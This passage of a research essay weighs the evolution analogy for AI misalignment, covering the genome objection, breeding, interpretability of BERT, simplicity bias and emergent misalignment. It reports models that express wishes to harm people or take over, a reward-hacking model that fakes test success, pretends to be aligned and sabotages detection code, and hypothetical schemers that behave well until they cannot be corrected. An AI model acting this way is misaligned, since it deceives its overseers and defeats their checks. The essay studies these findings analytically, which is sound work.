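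The genome is also small. If selection constrains about 250 million of its bases, and each base is one of four kinds, those bases hold at most 500 million bits. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. A short program can produce a large, regular structure, but 500 million bits can't set 100 trillion connections independently, so experience has to determine much of the wiring.

This is the basis of the genome objection to the argument about AI. Selection shaped the conditions under which people learn, such as which sensations a baby finds pleasant, and people learn most of their values under those conditions. Selection could have produced people who wanted fitness only through a genome that made adults want something highly abstract, whatever their language, upbringing and surroundings as children.

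If no genome could do this, the human case is very weak evidence that developers will fail to give an AI system the goal they intend. Developers adjust the equivalent of the brain, and brains that want something like fitness seem possible, since a few sperm donors appear to have them. A developer in evolution's position could choose only the size and layout of a network and a few settings of the learning algorithm, with no control over what the network then learned. That developer would probably fail too, but no company trains AI systems this way.

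Networks also have far more room for abstract concepts. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion weights that uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty and knows at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes up no more than about a millionth of the model's capacity. Once the model has the concept, training only needs to connect it to the model's motives. Carlsmith suggests that this connection could also take little capacity, because 50 bits can pick out one concept from about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰). But connecting the wrong concept may take just as little. A model that understands honesty also understands flattery, and the calculation doesn't show which of them training will select.

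The genome objection seriously weakens the strong reading but does not affect the weak one. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the network could represent doors and still learn to seek red things.

### Separate training runs

Pope also denies that humans are an example of a mind that learned in one environment and then behaved differently in another. People alive today grew up with shops, schools and contraceptives, and their brains learned from all of these; they did not grow up as foragers and then move to cities. In his terms, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of the same system on different data, so their different behaviour is unsurprising. Developers worry about a different case, in which a single trained system changes its behaviour when it meets something new.

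People learn some of their values from experience. For example, a person who has never tasted ice cream does not crave it. But some modern behaviour came from minds that had already formed. Millions of women who had grown up before the contraceptive pill existed started taking it in the 1960s. Many presumably already wanted fewer children, and the pill gave them a better way to act on that wish. The same minds behaved differently in a new environment without a change of goal, so this case supports only the weak reading.

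Pope argues that developers would repeat the human outcome only if they built a learner inside the training process whose objective did not include human values, gave it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and never checked what it learned. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. His argument is strongest for systems that do most of their learning in training. If AI systems come to learn much more during use, developers will directly control less of that learning, and the comparison with a genome will become more apt.

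### Why people do not plan for grandchildren

A missing concept can't be the whole explanation for the human mismatch. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, but they could count their grandchildren. A desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have matched fitness much more closely than people's actual mixture of motives. In an online exchange about the genome objection, one participant reported feeling a little happier at the thought of two grandchildren than of none, but worse at the thought of 100. On an ordinary day, wanting to read books influenced this person's behaviour more than any thought of descendants.

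The other participant replied that having the concept is only the first step. People must also sometimes want the thing, plan for it and carry out their plans. The plans must work, and genetic differences must affect how inclined people are to do all this. A desire for grandchildren may have failed at one of the later steps. For example, an ancestor who judged every decision by its effect on descendants 40 years later may have made worse decisions than one who acted on hunger, fear or fondness for children.

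The critic suggested several obstacles of this kind and asked whether AI systems face them too. Planning takes time and thought, and an AI system also has limited computing for each decision. Early humans may not have been intelligent enough to plan so far ahead, a limit that AI systems may outgrow. Selection usually modifies what already exists, and gradient descent may do the same. Genes affect thoughts and motives only through the growth of a brain, while weights affect a network's calculations directly.

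This reply refutes the claim that people fail to pursue fitness only because they lacked the concept, since a mind can understand a good proxy for fitness and still care more about other things. But we don't know which obstacle kept humans from pursuing fitness. If it was that genes shape motives only indirectly, the failure tells us little about AI, but if it was the effort that long-term planning takes, trained systems may well end up with simpler proxies too.

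### Reward and learned values within one life

Several critics prefer to compare AI training with how one person's values develop. The brain has reward circuits that respond to things like sweetness, warmth and company, and it strengthens the connections that led to rewarding results. The reward circuits correspond to the training objective, and the person's learned values correspond to the AI system's goals. Brains and artificial networks both change their connections gradually, partly by predicting what comes next and partly in response to reward.

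In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use this comparison to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They argue that selection can influence a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent and human learning both act on the connections that produce behaviour. Their example is a culture in which everyone considers lending money at interest immoral. They say we can very reliably predict that a child raised there will come to agree, so in this case "you do get what you train for".

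In a point-by-point reply to the essay, a forum user, S.K., objected that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex, which people still have in cultures that condemn it. The two examples are compatible, since upbringing probably has more effect when it does not compete with a strong innate reward.

Parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, so when cheating or bullying feels good, they have to work against that feeling. Developers can choose the rewards for an AI system, so in this respect they are in a better position than parents.

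The mismatch remains when training is compared with human learning. Most people don't try to maximize the activity of their reward circuits, and many would refuse a drug that did it for them, because they have come to care about their families, their work and much else. One commenter in the debate therefore sees a gap between people's values and their fitness, and another between their values and their future reward. In that commenter's version of the analogy, evolution corresponds to the whole field of AI research, which designs training procedures, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to a single training run. An AI system's goals could then differ both from what scores well in training and from what its designers wanted.

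Pope claims only that human learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low standard. Human learning is still a useful comparison because it provides billions of cases instead of one, and in many of them people come to share the values they were taught. This weakens the strong reading, on which a large difference is the default. But children start with human brains and human rewards, so their example can't show that AI systems will learn values as reliably.

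### Mutations and gradients

Each generation of selection provides very little information. In the butterfly experiment, the researchers kept about 40 of 200 females. Choosing one fifth of a population provides at most about 2.3 bits (the logarithm of 5 to base 2). By contrast, each step of gradient descent on a large model uses billions of slopes, one for every weight.

Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* connects this to the resulting goals. Its speakers are Doomimir, who thinks current alignment methods will almost certainly fail, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. Simplicia argues that many strange combinations of desires can do well if the only measure of success is how common an allele becomes. She says developers can supply as much supervision as they like, and that training a language model on billions of inputs, with an expected output for each, rules out most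 of the strange possibilities. She doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English.

Simplicia's argument applies better to predicting text than to reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict a text of 10,000 fragments gets a correction for nearly every one. If it instead takes 10,000 steps to complete a task and is rewarded only at the end, it gets one number for all of those steps. Developers can add rewards along the way, but a system that learns mainly from final results is closer to the position of an evolving animal.

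Barnett and colleagues say that fine control over the weights makes behaviour more predictable from the training data. This is plausible for situations that resemble the data. But when two goals earn the same reward throughout training, as in the mazes with red doors, the gradients do not favour either goal, no matter how many weights they cover. Using gradients therefore makes large failures in familiar situations less likely than the human case might suggest, but what a system will do in unfamiliar situations remains uncertain.

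### Breeders, dogs and hens

Because developers choose the examples and rewards, some writers think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Dogs are the encouraging example. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, when they see human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Dogs don't maximize their own fitness, but it would be odd to call them misaligned for that reason, since breeders never wanted them to.

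Still, the writer who developed this comparison doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might love its owners and yet replace humanity with owners it liked even better. Simplicia is less worried. She expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal when they became smarter than us.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir answers with cases in which breeding went wrong. Insects selected for small group size ate larvae rather than having fewer young. Choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection favours. The hens did lay more than their neighbours, which is what the breeder had selected for. A breeder who noticed the problem could select whole coops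 by their combined output.

Simplicia also argues, much as Sotala does with the moth breeder, that nobody says a farmer who breeds cows for milk is breeding them for fitness. By the same standard, natural selection optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want most of these things, so humans begin to look like an example of successful training.

But the hens show the limits of this redescription, because they did what the breeder had selected for rather than what the breeder wanted. Likewise, developers can't be much reassured that a system learned exactly what they rewarded, since they may have rewarded something other than what they wanted.

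In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a reply. He agrees that having intelligent designers helps, since people can check what they have made, anticipate problems and adapt the training, none of which evolution can do. But he doubts that they will anticipate enough. Natural selection could not prepare our ancestors for condoms. Similarly, he argues, language models have almost no training on how to treat a digital copy of a human mind that has altered itself to want only to work as an accountant.

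Harms thinks other differences on the list matter less. The reviewer argued that evolution selected for fitness, not for organisms that cared about fitness. Harms replies that reinforcement learning works the same way, because the reward depends on what a system does, not on what it believes or cares about. The reviewer also asked what in an AI system could correspond to liking sex. Harms suggests habits such as being polite, ending replies with a question and telling people what they want to hear. These tend to accompany good results in training but would be bad as ultimate goals.

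Harms is clearly right on the first of these points, but this does not change the inference from evolution. His list of habits shows that there are proxies a system could learn, but not that any system values them for their own sake. Foresight is a much more important difference, and it weakens the strong reading to the extent that developers use it. Harms says he does not see companies deliberately preparing their training data for future changes.

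### Whether training has a goal

When people point out that evolution has no goals, others often reply that gradient descent has none either. One commenter compares the people who start a training run to an alien who put the first self-copying molecule on Earth four billion years ago. The alien's hopes would be irrelevant to what evolved.

This is correct about the algorithm, which reduces a number without wanting it to be lower. It also fits Soares's point that evolution's lack of a goal does not by itself make misaligned AI less likely.

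But the comparison with the alien leaves out much of what developers do. They write down a criterion, examine the results, and change the criterion or the data if they dislike them. An alien who came back every few thousand years to do the same would have been much more like a breeder.

It isn't obvious what evolution's criterion would be if it were written down. Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment about replacing a child's DNA seems to assume that the criterion would count copies of a particular molecule. If it did, we would expect animals to carry many spare copies of their genome in each cell, since this would take few resources. Instead, human red blood cells lose their DNA as they mature. Selection favours variants whose carriers leave offspring with the same variants, and extra copies that never reach offspring make no difference.

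A loss function settles what the criterion is, but that is still not the same as what its designers want. Suppose developers want an assistant to give honest advice but reward it according to users' ratings, and users sometimes prefer flattery. An assistant that aims at high ratings will then score slightly better than the honest one the developers want. An assistant could also aim at neither honesty nor high ratings but at, for example, long conversations, because these happened to go with high ratings in training. Harms gives an extreme example of a bad criterion. If slaveholders had supplied the ratings, the system would have learned to argue for slavery.

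In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote from the book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish between what developers imagine they are asking for, what they actually train, and the preferences that develop inside the system.

Human evolution can illustrate only one kind of failure, in which the motives that a criterion produces differ from the criterion itself. Nobody chose that criterion, so nobody could have chosen it badly. People do choose the criterion when they train AI systems or breed hens, and they can choose a bad one. This second kind of failure strengthens the case for expecting AI systems to disappoint their developers, but the evidence for it comes from breeding and flawed rewards, not from humans' use of contraception.

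### How stable the standard is

The traits that selection favours change with the environment, whereas a loss function can stay the same through billions of training steps. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala took this kind of constancy as a reason to expect AI systems to be more reliable than humans. But developers usually train a language model in stages, and may reward it first for predicting text, then for answers that people like, and then for completing tasks that a program can check.

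Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a simple evolutionary model to study what such changes could do. Each copy of an agent can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, and each successful copy leaves two copies. Over ten typical generations, eight will reward the task and two will reward conduct. If a share *p* of the copies choose the task each time, the population multiplies by 2¹⁰ × *p*⁸ × (1 − *p*)²:

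| Share choosing the task | Population after ten generations, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 0 |

A single copy would do best by always choosing the task, because the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, they all die the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest when copies choose each option as often as the environment rewards it. Selection in this model therefore reproduces the environment's balance of rewards, including any mistakes people make in setting them.

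Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns by counting which choices the environment rewarded. In an invented example, the agent begins with a count of 1 for each choice, and people then reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. It now chooses the task 11 times in 102, or about 11% of the time. Its developers then move it to a test environment that rewards only the task. It chooses the task 25% of the time after 20 rounds and half the time after 80.

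With ten times as much experience of the original environment, the agent would need 800 rounds to reach one half. But if its memory holds only the latest 100 experiences, it would need about 45 rounds, no matter how long the original training lasted. Even when a complete reversal takes a long time, the agent breaks the rule more often from the first round.

The model describes an idealized learner. The researchers ran experiments with small neural networks, but they do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. The model nevertheless shows that a criterion can be explicit at every stage and still change enough to undo earlier learning. The stability that Sotala's argument depends on is therefore not guaranteed in AI training. Once developers notice the change, they can repeat the earlier training or mix it into the new training, which evolution cannot do.

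### Systems that understand their training

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines that human technology stays at its present level while selection continues for a vastly longer time, and asks what sort of people would become most common. They might value spreading their genes for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might have other long-term aims and spread their genes to gain power for those aims. This last possibility corresponds to what he calls a schemer, an AI system that performs well in training in order to gain power later.

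Natural selection has had little time to respond to contraception, whereas developers can retrain a system that openly does something they dislike. People's present behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what a fully trained system will do.

Carlsmith calls the analogy loose and lists several confounders. Selection acts on genomes, which build brains that learn values, so it shapes values only indirectly. Culture also accumulates, and customs and ideas undergo their own selection, so a change in how many children people have doesn't necessarily reflect a change in their genes. These confounders make it harder to apply the human case to AI, whatever conclusion someone draws from it.

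His remaining confounder is that human evolution has no clear counterpart to an AI system's future chance to escape or take over. No early human could have pretended to want children while waiting for natural selection to end. An AI system that understood its training might behave well until its developers could no longer correct it. Further training can correct a system that misbehaves openly, but this system would show no bad behaviour to correct. The possible danger is therefore greater than anything in the human example, but human evolution provides no evidence about how likely it is.

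## Byproducts, biases and chance in trained networks

Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of assuming that natural selection had favoured every part of an animal. A researcher who finds a feature in a trained neural network may similarly assume that it is there because it lowered the loss. If this were always true, developers could at least be sure that an AI system's goals, whatever they were, had helped it score well in training.

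But gradient descent adjusts weights, and each weight affects many behaviours. A change that improves one behaviour can alter others that had no effect on the loss. The network also starts with random weights and a fixed layout, and both influence what it learns. A feature can therefore have several origins, each with its own test:

| Why the network has the feature | Biological counterpart | Test |
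|---|---|---|
| It lowered the loss | Adaptation | Prevent it during training and see whether the loss ends up higher |
| It came with something else that lowered the loss | Spandrel | Prevent it and see whether the loss stays the same |
| The network's layout or earlier training favoured it | Developmental constraint | Look for it before the training in question starts |
| Chance | Genetic drift | Repeat the training with a different random seed |

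A random seed is a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. More than one row can apply to the same feature. For example, if two features would lower the loss equally, chance may determine which one the network acquires.

### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that researchers too often skip such tests. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticizes explaining a finished network with a plausible story while ignoring how it developed. She compares this to how people explained animals before Darwin. Cuckoos evolved to exploit other birds, but Europeans once believed that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing Christian hospitality to an honoured guest.

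One of Saphra's examples concerns grammar. Words with a close grammatical link tend to have similar representations inside a language model. This may be because the model groups words by grammar, but a model that had only learned which words occur together might show the same pattern, since grammatically linked words often do. "Football match" is a common phrase, for example, whereas "uncle" and "football" are rarely linked. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short, familiar phrases first, and then learn longer connections more easily when they can build them from those phrases.

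Saphra repeated the argument in September 2025 in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, adapting a remark about evolution by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the usual form of the algorithm, which estimates the slopes from a random sample of the data at each step. Her example was that some neurons in image-classifying networks respond strongly only to one kind of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but the networks performed better when researchers stopped them from forming during training. Saphra suggests that the neurons may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training.

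Researchers often test a neuron's importance by switching it off in the finished network. Saphra doesn't think this test is enough. If switching off a neuron makes the network worse at French, the neuron may have been processing French, or other parts of the network may simply have come to depend on it.

She accepts that some claims need no history. A researcher can learn from the finished network that a neuron responds to French, much as William Harvey could learn what the valves in veins do by studying living animals. But the history matters for explaining why the neuron is there. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during a network's training. Biologists have no comparable record of how human desires evolved. But companies rarely let outsiders see intermediate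 versions of their models, and outsiders can almost never compare several training runs of a large model.

### An attention pattern that might have been a spandrel

Saphra and her colleagues applied these ideas to BERT, a masked language model from 2018, which learns by filling in hidden words. Like similar models, it contains attention heads, components that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Some of BERT's heads specialize in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds".

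By 2019, researchers had observed this pattern and found that removing the specialized heads from a finished model did more damage than removing other heads. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* explains why neither finding settled whether the pattern mattered. It could have been a spandrel, or it could have been useful early in training and then become so entangled with everything else that the model could not do without it. Among 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds, those with a stronger pattern were no better at grammar or at filling in words, which was evidence against its importance.

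*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) tracked an attention pattern throughout training by measuring how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the correct word. It also tested grammatical ability with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should assign the first a higher probability. About 20,000 steps into training, the attention pattern appeared abruptly and the loss fell steeply. Grammatical ability jumped immediately afterwards.

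This order of events suggested that the pattern made the grammatical ability possible. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. Three models were trained for each setting and compared after 100,000 steps. In the table, a lower loss is better. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

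| Treatment of the pattern | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern reduced the models' advantage over guessing on the grammar test by more than a quarter and made them worse at filling in words. By the first test above, the pattern is more like an adaptation than a spandrel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have suppressed something closely related to the pattern, but they think the result would still show that the models needed some internal grammatical structure.

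The other rows give reason not to assume that a useful feature is as good as it could be. Rewarding the pattern made the models much worse at their main task without improving their grammar. Delaying the pattern had a small benefit, which was no longer statistically significant after 300,000 steps. With the penalty on, the models began to use a different strategy after about 6,000 steps, one that seems to have relied more on distant words. Ordinary training apparently adopted the grammatical pattern a little too early, because gradient descent follows the slope at each step regardless of where it leads later.

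### What later studies of grammar found

Chen and colleagues followed models through training, as the number of steps and the amount of text seen increased together. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026, *Attention Head Specialization*) separated the two by training small versions of BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes. The grammatical pattern again appeared abruptly, this time once the dataset was large enough. So the abruptness may be partly due to how much evidence the data contain, not only to how gradient descent proceeds.

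In a simplified mathematical model of attention, heads trained on too little data can become different from one another by fitting accidents of the sample. These differences lower the loss on the training data but don't help with new data. Heads that look specialized therefore don't prove that a network has learned anything useful, even if training favoured them.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined how language models match verbs to subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They studied ten training runs of a model with about 410 million weights and one run of a model with about a billion. The ten smaller models typically got 97% of the test pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 92% at the end of training, so the ability stayed roughly stable.

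The mechanism behind the ability changed during training. At first, two attention heads in the larger model carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but by step 18,000 a third head had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000. The number of neurons involved also tended to shrink. Someone who studied only the finished model would find a tidy mechanism and could easily assume that it had originally produced the ability.

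Biologists use the term developmental system drift for similar cases, in which a trait stays the same for millions of years while the genes behind it change. But drift has no consistent direction, and most of these mechanisms became smaller, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues suspect that the first, diffuse mechanism serves as scaffolding for a more specialized one, but they have not tested this.

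### A bias towards simple functions

The closest counterpart of developmental constraint is a bias that networks have before training. Consider a network with a single input *x*, which is either 0 or 1. The network outputs "yes" if *wx* + *b* is above zero and "no" otherwise. It can behave in four ways: always "yes", always "no", "yes" only when *x* is 1, or "yes" only when *x* is 0. If we draw *w* and *b* at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the four are not equally likely. The network gives the same output for both inputs 75% of the time, because *b* affects both outputs.

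Larger networks have a similar bias. Seven inputs that are each 0 or 1 can be combined in 128 ways, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible ways to answer those combinations, most of which have no pattern. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that networks with random weights nevertheless favour simple rules, as *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts. These networks had not been trained, so the loss cannot explain the bias. Ard Louis, one of those colleagues, also worked on the similar bias in RNA and other biological systems.

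A bias in untrained networks might not survive training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Chris Mingard, Louis and their co-authors combined the bias with a measure of how well each rule fits the training data to predict which rules trained networks would learn. The predictions were accurate for the small problems they studied. They concluded that the preference for simple rules is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complicated rules.

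The bias helps only when the right answer is simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that the bias should improve performance on structured data and harm it on data closer to random. Saphra makes the related point that an easy approach learned early in training can stop a model from finding a better one.

The bias matters most for goals when the training data fit two goals equally well. In the mazes with red doors, for example, the agent may learn whichever goal is simpler for its network to compute, whether or not the developers intended it. Nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of a goal such as honesty inside a large language model, so the bias does not by itself support either optimism or the strong reading.

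### Differences between seeds

Chance enters training through the starting weights and the random samples of data. The estimated slopes are less noisy when each step uses more data, just as drift is weaker in large populations. Chen and colleagues used 256 pieces of text per step, which makes the random error in a slope about one sixteenth as large as it would be with a single piece.

Chance can have a lasting effect on training, so that two runs with the same objective and data settle on different ways of handling new situations. Saphra and her colleagues trained the same text classifier many times with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which behaved differently on unfamiliar text. They then checked earlier stages of training to see whether some runs were merely slower and would eventually join the better cluster. Some runs did move to it, but models near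 the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to that cluster as training continued.

### Early experiments on learned goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration of goal misgeneralization in 2022, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

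Running right was a selected trait, since it reliably led to reward. Training could not favour the goal of getting the coin over the goal of reaching the end of the level, so some bias in the network or the learning process probably determined which goal the agent learned. The experiment confirms the weak reading in a simple agent. But the researchers built the ambiguity into the training levels, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen by accident.

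### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising result. They took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the narrow task of answering coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the security flaws. Afterwards, the models wrote insecure code and sometimes also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Some answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

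Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two control experiments, one that trained the model on secure code and one that trained it on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is especially informative about the cause because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the code no longer looked like a betrayal of the user.

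Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models (models with public weights). They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". To separate emergent misalignment from the general damage that fine-tuning can do, they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds tested. Three more showed it with only one seed, so chance in training determined whether the researchers detected any misalignment in those three.

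Tests at intervals during fine-tuning showed that, on average, a model that became misaligned had already learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps and was still behaving normally on other questions. Since a model can learn nearly all of the task without becoming broadly malicious, the malice looks like a byproduct.

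A wish to take over the world did nothing to help GPT-4o write insecure code, so it differs from proxies such as the taste for sugar, which selection favoured. If Pinker is right that music is a byproduct, the love of music is a closer parallel.

The distinction is less clear for other kinds of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models to give reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned by their measure, on average after 39% of the task learning. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that in models trained on risky financial advice, misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. Reckless medical advice disregards people's safety, which is part of what the test measures. In such cases, some of the measured misalignment is probably what the training rewarded.

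### Why the misalignment spreads

Training a network on one question can change its answer to another. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two features of the question. A coding question has features (1, 0), a question about advice has (0.8, 0.6), and a question about geography has (0, 1). Training on the coding question alone raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output then rises by 1 for the coding question, by 0.8 for the advice question and by 0 for the geography question. The rise for the advice question is a byproduct, much like the longer neck of the grazing animal when selection favoured long legs.

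Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found something similar in real models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each test question was to its representations of the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training examples tended to get more malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They took this figure from the layer of each model that predicted best, which somewhat overstates the strength of the correlation, but the relationship also held in many other layers.

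On this account, an inherited bias shapes the byproduct, because earlier training determined which questions the model represents as similar. The format of the training examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the examples in a different format, for instance turning bad medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

Other researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model learned from human writing. Li and colleagues dispute this. They found that instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce the same relationship with distance. They also found that the internal changes linked to misalignment were similar between models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice, but almost unrelated between models trained on medical advice and models trained on insecure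 code. This is good evidence against a single mechanism that makes models malicious. Features representing malicious characters may still contribute, since an instruction and a change of weights may affect the same features differently.

Researchers also disagree about which models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected, though the trend came mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets. It also found that models with the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, and that deception increased most consistently.

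Some reported effects have turned out to be artifacts. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, mainly because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. The misalignment was reproducible, but it was sensitive to details unrelated to ethics.

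These results support the weak reading, since the models' behaviour changed in ways nobody had trained for. They don't support the claim that a large difference is the default. Most open models in the largest replication did not show the effect consistently after training on insecure code. Developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier, and with GPT-4o they could reduce it by training in smaller steps.

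### Misalignment after reward hacking

Betley and colleagues deliberately trained models on bad behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether something similar could happen when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. They call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a working program might make the testing software stop early and report success.

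They first taught a model about such tricks, either in its prompt or through specially written documents. Then they trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to help write software to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

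The training tasks rewarded the cheating but not the sabotage, so only the cheating was a selected trait. To test how the two were connected, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost whenever it could, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This is close to the ideal test for a byproduct, since the rewarded behaviour remained while most of the misalignment that had accompanied it disappeared. The result also suggests an inherited bias. The model had presumably learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the new instruction weakened that association.

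Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which the same method reduced emergent misalignment in a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although carefully chosen prompts could still bring back much of the bad behaviour. They also cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training models on otherwise harmless examples of reward hacking caused misalignment too, though the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models.

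Anthropic's researchers used tasks they knew the model could cheat on and made sure it knew how, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often ordinary training produces saboteurs. But developers do sometimes reward cheating by accident. Someone who looked only at what the reward favoured would have predicted the cheating on programming tests but not the sabotage.
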